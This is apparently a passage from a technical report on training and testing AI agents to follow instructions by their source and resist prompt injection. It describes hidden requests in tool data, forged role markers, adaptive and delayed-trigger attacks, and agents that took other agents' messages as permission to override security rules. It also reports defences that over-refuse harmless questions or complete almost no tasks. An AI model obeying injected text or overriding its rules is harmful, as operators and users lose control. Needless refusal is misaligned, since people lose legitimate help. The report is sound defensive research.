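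Attestation could not have fixed the underlying problem in any case. It confirmed which company's model was running, but the danger came from the risky subagent's private instructions, which could be harmful even when the model's identity had been verified.

### What a valid signature establishes

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of robots that take orders through language models, puts the limit plainly. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a message and that nobody changed it afterwards. It doesn't show that the mission in the message is safe or correctly written. The same is true of Maya's firm, where the signature would be valid in every one of these cases:

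| What happens | What the signature fails to show |
|---|---|
| The printing company signs an invoice for €480, but the job cost €380 | That the statement is true |
| A thief steals the company's private key and signs an invoice with a new account | That the person using the key is its owner |
| An accountant with a grudge signs a payment to a friend | That the signer means well |
| An intern signs an order to pay a €620 bill | That the signer may give the order |
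| Maya signs a message into which she has pasted a stranger's email | That the signer wrote or even read every part |

The firm can deal with the intern by listing whose signatures may authorise which payments. It can limit the damage from a stolen key by cancelling it and giving keys short expiry times. To detect a false amount or a dishonest accountant, the firm needs evidence from outside the message, such as the original quote or a second person's approval.

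Signatures also depend on having the right public key. If the printing company started signing its invoices, the firm would have to learn the company's key, and a thief could email the firm a "new" key as easily as new bank details. The firm should confirm either change the same way, for instance by calling a number it already has.

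## Training models to go by source

Training can make a model less likely to obey text marked as untrusted, but it teaches the model to go by source only if nothing in the training data except the text's true role predicts the right answer.

If a model can get a fraction c of its training examples right by following whichever instruction comes first, learning to read role tags can improve its accuracy by at most 1 − c. For example, if the user's instruction comes before the tool's in 98% of examples, reading the tags can add at most two percentage points.

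### A training set on paper

Let each example contain two lines, "pay by card" and "pay by bank transfer". One is in a message from Maya and the other is in the invoice that the file tool returned. The right answer always follows Maya. Four things vary independently:

- who asks for which method (2 options)
- which line comes first (2 options)
- whether each line is casual or formal (4 combinations)
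- whether each line has imitated markers around it (4 combinations)

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 examples, which form 32 pairs of twins. Twins contain the same text in the same order and differ only in their genuine role tags, so their correct answers are opposite. A rule that ignores the tags gives both twins the same answer and is right about exactly one of them. Its accuracy is 50%, no matter how it combines wording, order, style and imitated markers.

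A full set would need all five roles and more kinds of variation:

| Variation | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|
| Every instruction, even a suspicious one, appears in every role | Ignoring whatever looks like an attack |
| The higher-ranked line comes first or last | Obeying the earliest or latest instruction |
| The firm's rule opens the system message or follows several paragraphs | Treating the start of the input as the operator's |
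| Casual requests appear in tool results, and JSON in user messages | Inferring the role from style |
| Imitated markers and claimed names appear in every role | Believing any text that announces a role |
| Maya changes her own mind | Never revising an instruction |
| Maya tells the agent to act on a file | Ignoring everything a tool returns |

The last row matters because the same text can be data in one session and a request in another. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to respond to new emails, the question is also a request, which the agent must still check against the operator's rules.

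Even a perfectly balanced training set makes shortcuts useless only on its own examples. Edelman and colleagues found that training against one kind of imitation barely helped with another. Developers also have to mix such a set with ordinary conversations, which restore the old correlations. If nine-tenths of the mixture is ordinary conversations in which order always matches rank, the order rule is right 95% of the time.

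### Preference training

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced a form of supervised training in which a model imitates answers that respect the hierarchy. The GPT-3.5 swap test showed that a model trained this way can refuse an override even when the operator wrote it.

Preference training adds a wrong answer to each example. SecAlign, a method from 2024, takes a request with some data and hides a second request in the data. The preferred answer responds to the first request, and the rejected answer responds to the second. Both requests come from the same collection of ordinary instructions, so their content and style don't reveal which one to obey. But SecAlign always puts the hidden request at the end of the data.

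Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that a large model trained this way returned an empty reply when an AgentDojo task began with a system message full of instructions and the user's request was the last instruction in the input. They then moved the hidden request to the start of the data in about half of the examples and replaced SecAlign's reference answers with the model's own. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B.

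| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Model's own answers, hidden request always last | 15.5% | 0% |
| Model's own answers, position varied (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The two 0% rates are weak evidence of security, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Meta-SecAlign raised task completion above the undefended 59.8% only for this model, which often failed to make a usable tool call before the training. The other models completed slightly fewer AgentDojo tasks with Meta-SecAlign than without it.

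The trusted request still precedes the data in Meta-SecAlign's training format, so order remains tied to the role. The attacks in training are also simple, and adaptive attackers still beat the model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, address the weak attacks and a problem in the training objective. If R is the odds that the model gives the preferred answer rather than the rejected one, the loss for one example is

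loss = log[1 + (R₀ / R)^β]

where R₀ is the same odds in a frozen copy of the undefended model and β is a constant. SecAlign computes R₀ with the hidden request present, when the undefended model tends to obey it. SecPO computes R₀ from the clean input.

Suppose the undefended model's odds are 1 to 10 with the hidden request and 1,000 to 1 without it, and that training has brought the odds with the request to 100 to 1. SecAlign compares the new odds with the first figure, so the model is 1,000 times better than its reference. Under SecPO, the reference is the second figure and the model is still ten times worse, so the pressure to improve remains stronger.

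SecPO also trains on attacks that another language model optimised against the model in training, with 240 attempts per example. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
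| AgentDojo, cases broken within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, fixed strong attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The adaptive row covers only 80 cases, so 8.8% is seven cases, but the difference from 78.8% is far too large to be chance. The attack method also differed from the one used in training. SecPO's main limitation is that it assumes the harness has already labelled every passage as trusted or untrusted, and that the model should never follow instructions in untrusted text. That policy doesn't cover a file that Maya has told the agent to obey, unless the harness relabels it.

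### Swapping the roles of two tasks

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built a training set of role-reversed pairs. They wrote 99 text-processing instructions, such as reversing a message or swapping the case of its letters. Each example puts one instruction in the system message and another in the user's message, and each tells the model to process the other message. Short programs compute both the preferred and the rejected answer. Each of the 9,544 examples has a counterpart in which the two instructions swap roles, and none contains anything that looks like an attack.

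"Conflict resistance" is a model's score under conflict divided by its score on the same task without conflict. Training raised the average by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma-4-12B, including on tool results and in languages absent from training. Average accuracy on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma.

However, the counterparts don't match exactly. The system version of every instruction refers to "the user message" and the user version to "the system message", so a model could get the right answer by always picking the instruction that mentions the user. It could also always pick the first instruction, because the system message always comes first. The wording can't explain the gains on other benchmarks, where it doesn't occur. Order might explain some of them, since the higher-ranked message usually comes first there too. Qwen models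 tend to favour later instructions, so learning the opposite preference would raise their scores. Testing the trained models with the lower-ranked instruction first would show how much they rely on order.

### Reinforcement learning on IH-Challenge

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a small program that grades answers. During training, an attacking model fills the slot, checks whether the model being trained breaks the high-ranked instruction, and revises the message. The tasks are otherwise easy, so a low score should mean the model handled the conflict between instructions badly.

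The rule for a correct answer works down the ranks. Let B be the set of answers still allowed and C the set that satisfies the next role's instructions:

new B = B ∩ C, if any answer satisfies both; otherwise B stays the same

Taken literally, this rule means the model should follow even a line in the invoice that asks for a cheerful tone, because nobody has forbidden it. But OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool text no authority of its own.

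Guo and colleagues varied the constraints and the attackers' wording widely. They put conflicting hostile text only in lower-ranked roles so that the grading program could stay fixed. Hostile wording therefore still predicts low rank. They partly offset this with tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it counts as failure. For example, a request might mention a password that the system message says is not confidential.

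| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks broken by human attackers who could revise | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI's fixed prompt-injection test, attacks resisted | 44% | 100% |
| System message followed over developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

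The result with human attackers is the most convincing, because 127 people worked for bounties that were usually $510 and made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model. But when Guo and colleagues trained another model specifically to attack it, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. The last two rows show that the defensive training also made the model noticeably less useful for ordinary tasks.

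The tasks with harmless but suspicious-looking requests were essential. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, guard against the same problem by training on compatible as well as conflicting instructions, using a logic solver to work out which ones apply.

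### Many levels of priority

Five roles may be too few for an agent that takes instructions from several departments, tools and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each instruction with a priority number. It introduces a benchmark, ManyIH, rather than a training method, but the benchmark tests an ability that such training would need. ManyIH shuffles the priorities independently of position and puts all the conflicting instructions in one message, so a model can't use order or role to tell which instruction to follow.

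The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. A coding task has about six instructions that should take priority, and one mistake fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks at its highest reasoning effort. If its errors were independent and all came from misjudging priority, its accuracy per instruction would be about 92%, since 0.92⁶ is about 0.61.

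The models' sensitivity to notation is more worrying. Changing the rule from "lower number wins" to "higher number wins" and using a different tag lowered GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the coding tasks by about 8 points each. Shifting the numbers by up to three without changing their order altered the pass or fail result in 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks. Some of those changes may be random variation between runs, but a model that only compared the numbers should show few changes beyond that. The tags are also ordinary text from a trusted party, and Zhang and colleagues leave forged tags to later work.

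### Surface patterns in trained defences

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what two small models had learned from StruQ and SecAlign by giving them two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused to answer questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model | First question | Second question |
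|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

These refusals are errors if the user asked both questions, though ignoring an extra question would be correct in a field reserved for outside data. The pattern matches the empty replies that led to Meta-SecAlign and likely has the same cause, which is that the training taught the models to distrust whatever came last.

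Li and colleagues' evidence on suspicious words is weaker for trained models than their summary suggests. They added words common in attacks to 113 harmless prompts. The trained models' refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 3 percentage points below to 12 points above those of the undefended models. The increases of 40 points or more occurred in two separate filters that screen prompts before a model reads them. The paper's third claim is that the defences generalise poorly to new topics. The evidence is lower accuracy in exams unlike the training data, but Li and colleagues didn't directly compare familiar with unfamiliar topics.

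The study shows that a model can be highly resistant to attacks and still rely on a crude rule. It doesn't show that training must produce such a rule, since Meta-SecAlign removed much of the damage by varying a single feature.

### Are frontier models harder to inject?

Developers of the leading models can reply that their training is far broader than StruQ's and includes attackers who adapt. Their models have improved on the usual tests. In the Meta-SecAlign study, Chen and colleagues gave commercial models a tool that returned text with a hidden instruction. The table shows how often the instruction succeeded. In SEP, the last benchmark, the instruction is typically a harmless extra question.

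| Model | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 27.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.2% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

GPT-5 almost never carried out a harmful action for an attacker, yet it answered the harmless questions more often than GPT-4o did. A model that gave tool text no authority would do neither. The developers may not train against extra answers because they consider them harmless, which would be reasonable. If so, the low rates on the first two benchmarks reflect the content of the instruction as well as its source.

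*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) found a similar pattern in 32 model configurations. Average compliance with the hierarchy was 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system message and 69.6% when a tool result contained text meant to interfere with the user's task. Several models resisted unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations.

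Results on harder attacks are less reassuring. On DTaP-Bench, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and cite 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6, though the two models ran in different harnesses. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports over 99% on tests with two levels of authority. But its successor GPT-5.4 failed most ManyIH tasks and, in Edelman's tests, obeyed imitated users almost as often as real ones. Mistakes about authority have also caused harm outside benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues report that some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

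So the reply is right that broad training makes common attacks much less likely to succeed, but these results don't show that the models have learned to judge authority by source.

### Training on a provenance signal

A harness could make the source easier to learn by attaching a marker that it draws afresh for each session. Suppose it picks the code R7K2, announces it once in the system message, and puts it before and after every passage from the firm or Maya. It also deletes the code from anything a tool returns. The training set would then include cases like these, in every position and style:

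| Command in the input | Right response |
|---|---|
| Maya's request with the current code | Follow it, within the firm's rules |
| A command with no code | Treat it as data |
| A command with a code from another session | Treat it as data |
| A command with a code that is wrong by one character | Treat it as data |
| A line in the invoice announcing a new code, then a command that uses it | Treat both as data |

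Changing the code each session extends the idea of twins to the marker itself. A code such as R7K2 is valid in one session and invalid in the next, so the model can't learn that a certain string looks official and has to compare each code with the one announced for that session. With a fixed marker, the model doesn't have to make this comparison, and Zhan and colleagues found alternative spellings that worked nearly as well as the genuine token.

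The training also needs two penalties. Let q be the share of commands with a valid marker, a the penalty for obeying an unmarked command, and b the penalty for ignoring a marked one that the model should follow. If the model should follow all the marked commands, the average penalty is

(1 − q) × a × P(obeys, unmarked) + q × b × P(ignores, marked)

If b, the penalty for ignoring a command with a valid marker, were zero, a model that ignored every command would score perfectly, much like the SecAlign agent that completed almost no tasks. If only one command in ten has a valid marker, ignoring every command is penalized as much as obeying every command only when b is nine times a, the penalty for obeying a command without a valid marker.

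Developers have tried several parts of this separately. StruQ trained models on fixed reserved delimiters, and other researchers trained them on added vectors and gaps in the position numbers. FATH used unpredictable tags but did not train models on them. IH-Challenge penalised both obeying attacks and refusing harmless requests. The combination of fresh codes, invalid codes in every position and the two penalties is this report's proposal and has no measured results.

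The scheme is weakest where the system message announces the code, because the model still has to read a role tag to tell the genuine code from a fake one in the invoice. The scheme reduces many judgements about roles to a single one, which has to be right. The model might also repeat the code in an email or a web request, so the harness would have to remove it from outgoing text and change the code if it leaked. ManyIH found that notation matters, so training should vary the markers' format as well as the code.

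### Held-out tests

A model trained this way should pass tests that differ from its training in more than wording. The basic test changes an instruction's actual role and then its cues, and only the change in role should affect the model's behavior. The cues should include a style of imitated marker that was absent from training, and some trials should put the lower-ranked message first.

Length and delay need separate tests. The operator's rule should still hold near the end of a system prompt longer than any in training. It should also hold after many exchanges, since Kariyappa and Suh found that compliance with a language rule fell to zero after eight exchanges. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) adds a harder case, in which planted text takes effect only after a later, harmless message from the user. It reports that Meta-SecAlign-70B never acted on such text in the turn when it arrived,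 but did so in 11.8% of cases one turn later. By then the text was part of the conversation history, which the model's single-turn training had not covered.

Another test should change the language of the competing instructions. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) introduces XIH-Bench, which does this with six languages while keeping the conflict the same. The benchmark also runs each task without a conflict, so that a model's weakness in a language isn't mistaken for disobedience.

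Tests without an attack should count as much as tests with one. The model should answer two questions from the same user, accept a genuine change of account, act on a file when Maya delegates authority to it, and work with commands as text without obeying them. Chen and colleagues tested the last of these by asking models to reword imperative sentences without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign-70B did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, so training against injections can improve this skill.

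To test whether the model uses the marker, testers should remove valid codes, swap codes between sessions and plant false announcements. If removing the code from Maya's request changes nothing, the model is still relying on other cues.

Finally, testers should let an attacker who knows the defence make many attempts against the finished model. Even if the defence holds in 300 independent trials, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.
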